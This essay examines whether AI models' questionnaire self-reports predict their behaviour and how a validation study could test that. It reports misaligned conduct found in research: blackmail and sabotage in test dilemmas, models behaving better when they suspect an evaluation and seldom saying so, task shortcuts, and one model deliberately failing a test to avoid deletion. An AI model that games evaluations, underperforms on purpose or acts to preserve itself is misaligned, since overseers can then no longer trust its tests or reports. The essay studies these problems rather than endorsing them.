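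Another of their experiments shows that training can improve a test result without improving much else. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in dilemmas similar to those in the test. Misconduct on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples also contained careful ethical reasoning. But training on these similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas, improved the test result just as much and did better on the audits.

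The same thing happened in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its training included dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

These experiments tested conduct, not questionnaire answers. But if training can improve conduct on one kind of test while leaving other conduct largely unchanged, it could probably also improve questionnaire answers while leaving conduct largely unchanged, since the model only has to produce a different number. Schools have a milder version of this problem when teachers prepare a class for one particular exam.

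A model's answer can also depend on how the question refers to it. After training on the documents, the models answered questions about what "you" think differently from questions about what "Claude" thinks, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. Names also affected behaviour. In a test where an AI system could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave that system a name other than Claude. We would not expect a pupil's view of her own mathematics to depend on whether a form called her "you" or Anna. For a model, it is unclear whether the answer to an item that begins with "I" describes the character that the developer trained or something broader.

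### Making a good impression

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Psychologists detect it with statements that are too good to be true of most people. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one from a 1960 scale: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". A person who agrees with many such statements is probably exaggerating. The inference is weaker for a chatbot, because its developer may have trained it to admit mistakes whenever a user points them out.

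In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's answers changed when it saw more questions at once. They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4 and other models in batches of different sizes, with a new session for each batch. When the batches grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's average agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five traits moved in the direction that people generally prefer, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. With batches of ten, the shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, and it was generally larger in newer and bigger models.

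The change of 1.20 in GPT-4's position relative to people is large, but it does not mean that GPT-4's bias is 1.2 times as strong as the human bias, because the experiment did not compare people's answers to small and large batches.

The experiment also can't show which answers were less accurate, because that would require a measure of behaviour. On single items, GPT-4's averages for four of the five traits were within about a third of a point of the middle of the scale, which may just mean that its answers were noncommittal. If a developer has trained a chatbot to be friendly and calm, the more flattering answers could be closer to how it behaves.

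Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, compared models with people more directly. They gave nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the same 50 personas with known levels of the Big Five traits. Each persona answered a questionnaire twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. When told to impress, all nine models shifted their answers in the desirable direction on all five traits, by amounts comparable to those in studies that told people to fake their answers.

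This comparison is rough because the human studies used various questionnaires and scoring methods. Okada and colleagues also divided the average shift by how much the shifts varied between personas, so a modest shift that is nearly the same for every persona gets a high value. A model that makes a good impression when told to has mainly shown that it follows instructions. The experiment with batches is better evidence of how models answer without such an instruction.

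Okada and colleagues then tried a remedy that psychologists use with people. In their second questionnaire, the model had to choose which of two statements better described the persona. The statements in each pair concerned different traits but were almost equally desirable. The shift was statistically significant in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but in only four with matched pairs.

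Scores from the pairs matched the personas' intended traits somewhat less closely than scores from ordinary ratings did, perhaps partly because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. For most models, the scores from the pairs still correlated at least .50 with the intended traits.

The researchers could check this accuracy only because they had chosen each persona's traits. A chatbot without a persona has no assigned traits to compare its answers with, so more consistent answers would not necessarily be more accurate.

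### Agreement, wording and the order of options

Researchers have also compared other response biases in models and people, though the comparisons vary in quality.

| Bias | Language models | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift under an instruction to make a good impression | Large for all five traits | Similar in size | Okada and colleagues |
| Share of the differences in Big Five scores that comes from a habit of choosing high or low numbers | 81% to 90% | 9% to 16% | Meyer and colleagues |
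| Answers that change when the options appear in reverse order | 38% | Few | Jung and colleagues |
| Answers that change when an item has new wording | 39% | Roughly similar for most models | Jung and colleagues |

The largest known difference between a model's self-report and a student's is in the habit of choosing high or low numbers regardless of what the item says. If a model agrees that it enjoys mathematics and also agrees that it finds mathematics boring, reversing the second rating before adding the two gives a score in the middle of the scale. That score looks like a moderate attitude but may contain no information about attitude.

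A tendency to agree does not fully explain social desirability bias in models. Salecha and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a version of the questionnaire with every item reversed, so that the desirable answer was usually to disagree. The shift toward desirable answers fell from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations.

They found that shuffling the items made little difference and that paraphrased items produced a similar shift. This is compatible with Jung and colleagues' finding that 39% of answers changed when they reworded items, because individual answers can change in both directions and leave the average where it was. A model's average over many items is therefore probably more stable than its answer to any one of them.

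Averaging ratings across items does not correct for a preference for the first or last option if every item lists its options in the same order, because the preference pushes all the ratings the same way. Researchers can reduce this bias by reversing the options on half the items.

### Familiar questionnaires and suspicion of a test

The best-known psychological questionnaires are available online, so models have probably been trained on the items, the scoring keys and many discussions of what the scores mean. Ye and colleagues warn that a model's answers may then reflect patterns in its training text rather than its own tendencies. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognise a personality questionnaire from five items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a personality questionnaire shifted its answers about as much as showing it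 five items at once. The bias also appeared in answers to paraphrased items, which suggests that it doesn't depend on memorising the exact wording.

Pupils also know when they are filling in a questionnaire, and some have seen similar ones before. This does little harm when their answers are compared with scores on a mathematics test, because a pupil who wants to look good at mathematics still has to solve the problems. But when a model's answers are compared with its behaviour, signs that it is being tested can distort both.

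Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and the figure would be more informative if we knew how often the model does the same in ordinary use.

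Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested is not a reliable way to find out. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites earlier AISI testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. Statements about being in a test are also self-reports, and here they left out most of the cases in which the models recognised one.

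A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for criterion validity if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic used tools to read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, that activity indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about the direction or size of the effect.

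There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. But Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports an effect in the same direction from work at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' awareness of being in a test, and decreased when they added it.

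A questionnaire could look more valid than it is if some models suspect they are being tested. Suppose one model suspects this and another does not. The first describes itself as honest and behaves honestly in the behavioural test, while the second gives less flattering answers and takes shortcuts. Their self-reports would match their test results, but the two models might take shortcuts equally often with ordinary users.

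Tests of ability are safer, because a model can't solve harder problems just because it suspects it is being tested, although it can still fail on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. A pupil might also do this, but teachers rarely have to allow for it.

### What research on students can still teach

Many of these problems are familiar to education researchers. Wording affects the answers of both students and models, and so does the wish, or the trained tendency, to make a good impression. Methods developed for people can therefore be a useful starting point for studying models, as the matched pairs were. Salecha and colleagues recommend following the old advice to combine self-reports with behavioural data.

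Vague standards also affect both kinds of self-report. The students in Lira and colleagues' research differed in how many hours they meant by "a lot of homework", and the models that Jackson and colleagues tested differed over whether a program can make an "effort". Ye and colleagues use the term "construct equivalence" for the requirement that a trait or attitude should mean the same thing for models as for people.

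A model usually has no memory of its earlier conversations, so if researchers ask how many of its answers contain a disclaimer, it can't look back and count them. A pupil asked how many hours of homework she does can think back to the evening before.

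## Do models have knowledge of their own behaviour to report?

A model with no memory of its earlier conversations could still describe its habits correctly, for two reasons. Training may have left information about a habit in the model, which the model uses when it answers. Or the same training may have produced both the habit and the description, without the description depending on the habit.

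Suppose one pupil rates herself good at mathematics because she remembers her marks, and another does so because her parents praise her. The second pupil's parents also pay for a tutor, who raises her marks. Among many pupils of either kind, self-ratings would correlate with marks. But if their marks fell, pupils of the first kind would lower their self-ratings, while pupils of the second kind would keep theirs for as long as the praise continued.

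For language models, the two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | If answers draw on information about the behaviour | If training shapes answers and behaviour side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Change the behaviour | The self-report changes to match | The self-report changes only if the new training happens to affect it too |
| Let a second model study the first one's behaviour | The first model still predicts itself better | The second model does about as well |
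| Ask about a habit that nobody deliberately trained | The answer is still informative | The answer is mostly a guess |

A correct answer can also come from general knowledge about AI assistants. A chatbot that says it agrees too readily with users may be right only because most chatbots do, and an answer that any chatbot could give does not help a buyer choose between them.

Criterion validity requires only that questionnaire answers correlate with behaviour, for whatever reason. But if the correlation comes from a common cause, it can disappear when a developer changes how it trains self-descriptions, so a questionnaire that predicted behaviour in last year's models might not work on this year's.

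### Habits that models describe without being told

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, or trained them further on a limited set of examples. In one experiment, the models learned to pick the riskier of two options, although no example labelled an option as risky. The researchers then asked about the model's predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, in a question quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), and the model answered "Risk-seeking".

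*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models. After training on risky choices, every answer to questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" fitted the trained habit. After training on insecure code, 82% to 85% of answers did, and after training on a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word, 56% to 72% did. The answers were specific to the trained habit. When the researchers applied the internal change learned from risky choices to the questions about code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of answers described the habit the questions asked about.

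Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for more than a one-word description. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. When choosing for Macbeth, for instance, the models compared flats that differed in five features, such as ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights that set how much each feature counted. They trained the models on 50 choices per character that followed from these weights, but never showed them the weights.

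In separate sessions, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The answers correlated .54 (GPT-4o) and .50 (GPT-4o mini) with the weights estimated from the models' new choices. For the original versions, which had not seen the examples, the correlations were .10 and -.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the higher correlations.

The models also did fairly well with new characters whose preferences they had not been trained on (.46 and .40). Common sense could explain much more of the result here. A model that assumes Jean Valjean would want a cheap breakfast cereal can use this assumption both to make the choice and to describe it.

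*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) uses a method closer to a questionnaire. Narrow training on bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning them on right answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' worst replies to provocative prompts and had the models rate themselves, for instance as harmless or harmful. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives averages over the three sizes.

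| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | .07 | .04 |
| Wrong trivia answers | .71 | .62 |
| Wrong, then right trivia answers | .43 | .14 |
| Insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | .24 | .23 |

Across all 15 versions, the two scores had a strong between-model rank correlation of .79, and Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking models about themselves yields useful information about their safety. The third row is less reassuring, because training on right answers cut the trivia models' self-assessed harmfulness by 77% but their measured harmfulness by only 39%. The gap was largest in the two smaller sizes. If the self-ratings had drawn on information about the behaviour, they should have stayed higher. The retraining seems to have changed how the models described themselves more than how they behaved.

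### One change behind both

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied how fine-tuning on risky choices changes a model internally. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Adding the same list to the activations each time shifts them in one direction and can change what the model writes. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuning on risky or safe choices had nearly the same effect as adding one such direction. For a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with the direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

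The researchers suggest that the model already represents a general concept, such as risk, and uses it in many tasks, and that training pushes the model towards that concept. If so, a model pushed towards risk will choose both the risky lottery and the word "risk" to describe itself, without needing information about its past choices.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the same result as a sign that the self-description comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. That is possible, but a common cause seems the simpler explanation. Plunkett and colleagues did not test for introspection in their own study, and they say that training on the choices might have made the models describe the weights accurately as a side effect.

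### Models that predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The models had to predict simple properties of an answer, such as its second character or whether it favoured the wealth-seeking option. After training on examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted these properties correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%.

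The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without retraining it to predict its own behaviour. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. This is probably the best evidence that a model's statements about itself can track changes in its behaviour.

But GPT-4o's accuracy before any of this training was 32.6%, about what it would have achieved by always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its answer to the prompt internally and then pick out the second character. This could work for an answer of a few words, which fits the models' failure to predict properties of longer ones, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. It would be of little use for a questionnaire, because an item like "I tend to agree with users" concerns many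 conversations, which a model can't work out in one step.

One of their tests did resemble such an item. The models predicted whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how a change in the prompt would affect their own behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. Training improved the models' predictions even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. The researchers do not claim that the models used introspection. Better predictions alone would not show that they did, because a second model might have learned to predict the first model's behaviour just as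 well.

### Evidence against self-knowledge

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, gave 15 models three tests of whether they could foresee their own output:

| Test | What the model had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Which words it would list as related to a given word | Best model 63% |
| Refusal | Whether it would answer a request, including dangerous ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro only 32% |
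| Difficulty | Which of two questions it would find harder, from its ranking of four | About 70% for larger models, 60% for smaller ones |

Random guessing would score 50%. Averaged over the tests, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the models on ordinary benchmarks, scored 50%, lower than the small Qwen 2.5 7B (58%).

The 50% baseline is too low. Most of the words offered in the association test did not appear in the models' lists, so a model could have beaten 50% by always answering no. Gemini's 32% on refusals is much worse than guessing. When models were wrong about refusals, they had usually predicted that they would refuse and then answered. They seem to have been describing the rules they are supposed to follow rather than what they do. The measure of refusal was also partly a self-report, because each model judged whether its own reply had answered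 the request.

Models may not even have special access to their knowledge of language. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, which made one of them ungrammatical. They measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. The two preferences never correlated above .25. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a model that differed only in the random numbers its training started from.

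This control is stricter than comparing Llama with GPT-4o, because a model might predict itself well just by resembling itself. But the questions were about English rather than the model, so a model could have followed the instructions by answering from what it had learned in grammar books. The low correlations are therefore weaker evidence about self-description.

In the most relevant test of current models, by Blandfort and Pawar, models predicted their own behaviour poorly from a description of the situation (.04). Each model's predictions about specific test questions correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with that of other models. The average of the other models' self-reports predicted a model's behaviour better (.35) than its own self-reports did (.24). Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no significant improvement over smaller models, but the comparison was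 too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

Asking about "you" rather than about AI agents in general did lower the predicted rate of harmful behaviour, by 15 percentage points on average. So the self-reports contained general knowledge about AI assistants and a bias in the model's favour, but little information about the particular model.

Some researchers have instead tested whether models can detect their momentary internal states. In one experiment at Anthropic, Claude models could sometimes tell that a researcher had added a concept to their activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reproduced this with open models, then added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In these trials, two models that had passed the original test still often reported an internal intervention, so they may only have noticed that something was unusual.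 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on models' access to their own states as mixed. Even clear evidence that models can detect a momentary state would not show that they know their habits, which are the subject of questionnaires.

### Changing a model from the inside

If one disposition shapes both what a model says about risk and how it gambles, changing that disposition internally should affect both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four small open models. They shifted the activations in the same direction while a model filled in a questionnaire and, separately, while it played a game of risk. They used two questionnaires, a Big Five inventory and one about willingness to take risks, and two games, one with cards and one with a balloon that may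 burst when pumped.

The pushes mostly did not change self-reports and behaviour together. Pushes based on descriptions of a risk-taking person changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of 40. The pushes with the largest effects on behaviour had weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports. One kind of push changed both, but only 32% of its effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The directions that changed self-reports were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour, so a push along one hardly moves the activations along the other.

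If two separate settings controlled how cautious a model says it is and how cautiously it behaves, the correlation between questionnaire and behaviour across versions of the model would be the correlation between those settings. The questionnaire would look valid if the developer's training had always raised both together. If the next round of training raised only the first, the questionnaire score would improve but users would not see more cautious behaviour. A better score after a safety fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked. Kocielnik and colleagues found that self-report and behaviour could even change in opposite directions in all four models.

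The study covers one trait, and its artificial interventions may not resemble what training does. Fine-tuning Gemma on risky choices did change how it described itself, so training can apparently link a model's self-description to its behaviour, even if the link is normally weak. The researchers also suggest this.

### From trained habits to ordinary items

A model's success at describing its own behaviour after narrow training does not show that its answers to ordinary attitude items reflect such self-knowledge. One word can describe the habit of a model that always takes the risky option, but ordinary chatbots have more complicated habits. They may give in to users in moral dilemmas but not about arithmetic, and an accurate self-rating would have to average over such situations.

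The training also affected the concept that the question mentioned. Training may not link an item like "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" to how a chatbot treats a rude user in the same way, since developers may use different examples to train the self-description and the conduct. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report habits they have picked up, describes this kind of self-awareness as unreliable without such training.

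Fine-tuned versions also vary far more in harmfulness than chatbots on the market do. In a group of models whose harmfulness varied only 30% as much, the earlier calculation for restriction of range would reduce the .79 correlation between self-assessed and measured harmfulness to about .36. Self-assessment would still predict as well as students' self-beliefs do. But this estimate holds only if the two measures are related in the same way among ordinary chatbots, which have not been deliberately damaged and repaired as these models were.

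Developers could try to train self-knowledge directly. In the experiment with Macbeth and his flats, further training on accurate reports raised the correlations from about .5 to about .75. For untrained preferences, they rose from between .40 and .46 to about .70. Blandfort and Pawar were less successful when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour they had studied, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement did not transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

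### Limits of human introspection

People also lack full access to the causes of their behaviour. In experiments published in 1977 by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were demonstrably not the causes. People can report more accurately when the task is well defined. Plunkett and colleagues cite a correlation of about .80, the highest on record, between the weights people say they give to features of a choice and the weights they actually use.

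A pupil needs little introspection to judge whether she is good at mathematics, because she can remember her marks. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a similar record by showing them their own measured behaviour in other situations. This raised the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour from .04 to .19, but another model given the same record predicted their behaviour better, with a correlation of .28. A teacher who knows a pupil's marks might also predict her next exam result better than the pupil does.

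## What would an adequate validation study of a model questionnaire look like?

Ye and colleagues see limited scientific value in studies that only give a model a questionnaire and report its scores. A validation study has to test whether the scores serve a stated purpose, because evidence for one purpose may not support another. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and two other bodies, already applies this rule to tests given to people, and says that nobody should speak of "the validity of the test" without saying what the scores are for. In one of its examples, a school district tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may well predict how children will do in kindergarten, but that does not by itself justify turning children away, because those with low scores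 could be the ones who would gain most from going.

Kane (2013) explained how to apply the rule in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. Researchers write down each step from the answers to the decision, with its assumptions, and then check whether those assumptions are plausible. More ambitious claims need more support. Kane adds that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a decision based on that score.

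*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this approach to machine learning. It recommends stating the intended inference, listing the conditions under which it holds, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. For example, a model's score on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, can support a claim about its accuracy on new pictures of the same kind, but a claim about progress in image recognition generally needs further evidence.

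Researchers can easily miss a step when the evidence comes from several studies, which *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes as common in AI research. For example, suppose one study finds that questionnaires work for assigned personalities, and another finds that ordinary chatbots give stable answers. Together, these findings do not show that an ordinary chatbot's answers predict what it writes.

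### Three uses of a questionnaire

| Use | One data point is | What the study has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | A model | Models with better scores tend to behave better |
| Predicting one model's conduct in deployment (with real users) | A model in one kind of situation | Predicted rates of a behaviour are close to the real ones |
| Flagging answers that are likely to be wrong | An answer | Low ratings pick out enough wrong answers to justify checking them |

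A correlation that is useful for ranking models may be almost useless for predicting what one model will do. Suppose the rate at which models admit mistakes has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models. Someone who predicts the average rate for every model will typically be wrong by 20 points. Someone who uses a questionnaire that correlates .40 with the behaviour will typically be wrong by 20 × √(1 − .40²), or about 18 points.

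Predictions about deployment also have to hold outside the laboratory. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* points out that many companies use models as agents, with software called a scaffold that connects the model to tools such as email and files. A questionnaire might state that a newer version will replace the model tomorrow and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to notice this news in an email, surrounded by chat about lunch and a fire safety policy. The paper acknowledges that whether answers carry over from one setting to the other is an open empirical question.

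Replacing the questionnaire with a laboratory test of behaviour doesn't remove the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites AISI work in which the phrasing of users' messages substantially changed models' behaviour, so a test with one style of message may not predict behaviour with another.

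Flagging answers doesn't require comparing models. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and low ratings flag 60 of them along with 180 of the 900 right answers. A person who checks the 240 flagged answers will find 60 errors, whereas 240 answers chosen at random would contain about 24. Checking only the flagged answers could save a company a lot of work, unless the 40 missed errors are too serious.

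### Measuring whether models admit mistakes

One hypothetical example is a study for companies that want to rank coding models by how openly the models report faults in their own code.

"Admitting mistakes" is too vague to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A study could define admitting a mistake as follows: after an automatic test has shown the model a fault in a program it wrote, the model names that fault in its summary for the user. This definition excludes faults the model never learns about and admissions it makes only after a user complains.

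Each model writes programs for a range of tasks. The test result appears in the conversation, and the model then writes its summary. Two people decide whether the summary mentions the fault, without knowing which model wrote it or that model's questionnaire score. Another language model could rate most of the summaries, but only after researchers check its ratings against the human ones.

The raters also need summaries of programs that passed the test. Otherwise a model that ends every summary with an invented fault could get credit when it happened to be right. Vague warnings that the code may contain errors should not get credit either.

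Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of their mistakes will come from hard tasks. If models are less open about mistakes on hard tasks, stronger models would look less open than they are. The researchers could check this by comparing how open each model is about its mistakes on easy and hard tasks.

A pilot should show whether the models differ enough to rank. If nearly all of them name nearly every fault, no questionnaire can predict the differences, and the researchers need a harder situation, such as one where the user has asked for a working program by tonight.

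The pilot also shows how many summaries each model has to write. Suppose models name 60% of faults on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The reliability of a rate measured from n faulty programs is the variance of the true rates divided by the total variance, which includes chance:

reliability = .15² / (.15² + (.60 × .40 − .15²) / n)

This gives .51 for 10 faulty programs per model and .81 for 40. The programs should come from different tasks, because 40 attempts at one task would mostly show how a model handles that task.

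The questionnaire asks about the same behaviour, with items such as "When a test shows a fault in my code, I name the fault in my summary". Half the items should describe the opposite behaviour, so that a tendency to choose high numbers doesn't raise the score. The models answer the items in separate sessions from the programming tasks, since statements about honesty could make them more honest in the tasks.

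### How many models the study needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the correlation is real. At the usual 5% level, the number of independent respondents is approximately

n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh r is ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), a transformation that makes the sampling error of a correlation nearly the same whatever its size.

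| True correlation | Similar result among students | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| .12 | Attitude to mathematics and achievement | 543 |
| .20 | Conscientiousness and achievement | 194 |
| .35 | Self-efficacy and achievement | 62 |

Education researchers can find 543 pupils in one large school, but most of the studies that compared language models had between 7 and 25 models. If a study of 25 models finds a correlation of .12, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -.29 to .49. The true correlation could be negative, or as strong as the one between mathematics self-efficacy and mathematics scores in PISA. A study of 25 models has 80% power to detect a correlation only if the true value is at least .54.

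The figures in the table also assume perfect measurement. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .90 and the researchers collect 40 faulty programs per model, a true correlation of .35 will appear as about .30, and they need 86 models instead of 62. With 10 faulty programs per model, they need 138. Human ratings can be less reliable than this. In Contreras's study, the reliability of the models' average ratings was between .31 and .62, depending on the scale.

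More runs make each model's score more precise, but they cannot replace more models. Twenty-five models give 25 pairs of scores whether each model runs 30 times or 3,000 times. In the factor analysis of the questionnaire, Contreras weighted each of a model's 15 runs by 1/15 so that every model counted once.

### Why models from one developer are not independent

A developer usually trains its models on similar data with similar methods. Suppose one developer trains eight models both to report faults and to describe themselves as open about faults. They would strengthen the correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour, but all eight data points would come from one training decision.

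*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for such similarities in 349 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by random choice among the wrong answers. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often.

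Models from different developers are not necessarily independent either. In another dataset, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Some published figures make models look more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models from different developers correlated between .74 and .82 on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the events happened and the forecasts were unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the errors would still correlate .80. *Detecting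 Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' answers were worth only about 1.6 independent ones, but accurate models would often agree just because they were right.

Models from one family can also differ a good deal. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash ranked business ventures very differently, although the judgements of GPT-5 variants correlated closely (.80 to .97).

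Statisticians account for such similarities by dividing the sample size by a number called the design effect. The result is the equivalent number of independent cases. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to only 350 different prompts, and responses to the same prompt resembled one another. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

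For a correlation across models, the design effect is roughly

1 + (m − 1) × a × b

where m is the number of models per developer, and a and b are the shares of the variance in questionnaire scores and in behaviour that lie between developers. Suppose the coding study recruits 100 models, four from each of 25 developers, and both shares are .60. The design effect is 1 + 3 × .36 = 2.08, so the 100 models are worth about 48 independent ones. The study needed 86, and its power falls to about 54%. Extra models from the same developers would help only a little. However many they contributed, the equivalent number could not exceed 25 / .36, or about 69.

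The values of .60 are assumptions. The studies of shared errors compare answers to the same questions but do not measure how much developers differ in self-reports or conduct, so the researchers would have to estimate both shares from their own data.

Researchers can get large samples by including small and old open models, as Zierahn and colleagues did with 244 models. But a questionnaire that distinguishes a weak model from a strong one may not distinguish the three or four models a company is considering.

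### What the questionnaire has to add

Even a clear correlation may be useless if a company could make the same prediction from information it already has. Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction that a questionnaire provides beyond that information. Among the Chinese pupils in Rost and Feng's study, for example, conscientiousness and three other scales did not improve prediction beyond what the pupils' sex and self-concept already provided.

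For a language model, the obvious things to include are the developer and the size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers use factor analysis to extract abilities from benchmark scores, the main factor tends to be a stand-in for model size. Questionnaire scores could have the same problem. Suppose that naming faults correlates .50 with size and .35 with the questionnaire, and that size and the questionnaire correlate .60 with each other. The share of variance that the questionnaire adds to size is

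(.35 − .50 × .60)² / (1 − .60²) = .004

or 0.4%. If the questionnaire were unrelated to size, it would add 12%. Many companies do not publish the size of their models, so researchers may have to use the price or a general benchmark score instead.

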